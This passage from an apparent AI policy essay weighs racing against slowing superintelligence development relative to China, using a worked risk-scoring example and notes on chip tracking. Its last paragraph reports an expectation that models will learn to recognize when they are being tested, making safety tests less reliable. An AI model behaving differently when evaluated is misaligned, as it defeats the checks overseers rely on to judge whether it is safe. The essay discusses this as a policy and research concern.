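| Could anyone enforce a limit? | Yes, by tracking chips and banning some research | Yes at home, with more difficulty abroad | Not on China |

A different estimate of China's response can be enough to change whether slowing down looks better than racing. Suppose that if the United States races, there is a 20 percent risk of losing control of AI and a 10 percent chance that China builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. A slower American pace would cut the first risk to 12 percent. Someone who considers the Chinese outcome half as bad as losing control would score racing at 20 + 5, or 25, where higher is worse. If slowing down raised China's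 chance to 30 percent, its score would be 12 + 15, or 27, slightly worse than racing. If it raised China's chance only to 15 percent, its score would be 12 + 7.5, or 19.5, clearly better than racing.

Researchers can get better evidence on some of these questions fairly soon. They can measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones and how the gap changes when American companies delay a release. Governments can test chip tracking on a small scale and see how many chips go missing.

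Testing whether superintelligence can be built safely is much harder, because the decisive test would be to build it, and prohibitionists want to prevent that. Tests on weaker models help, but Pachocki expects them to become less reliable as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As thezvi objects, Amodei hasn't explained why he thinks the company would find out in time.
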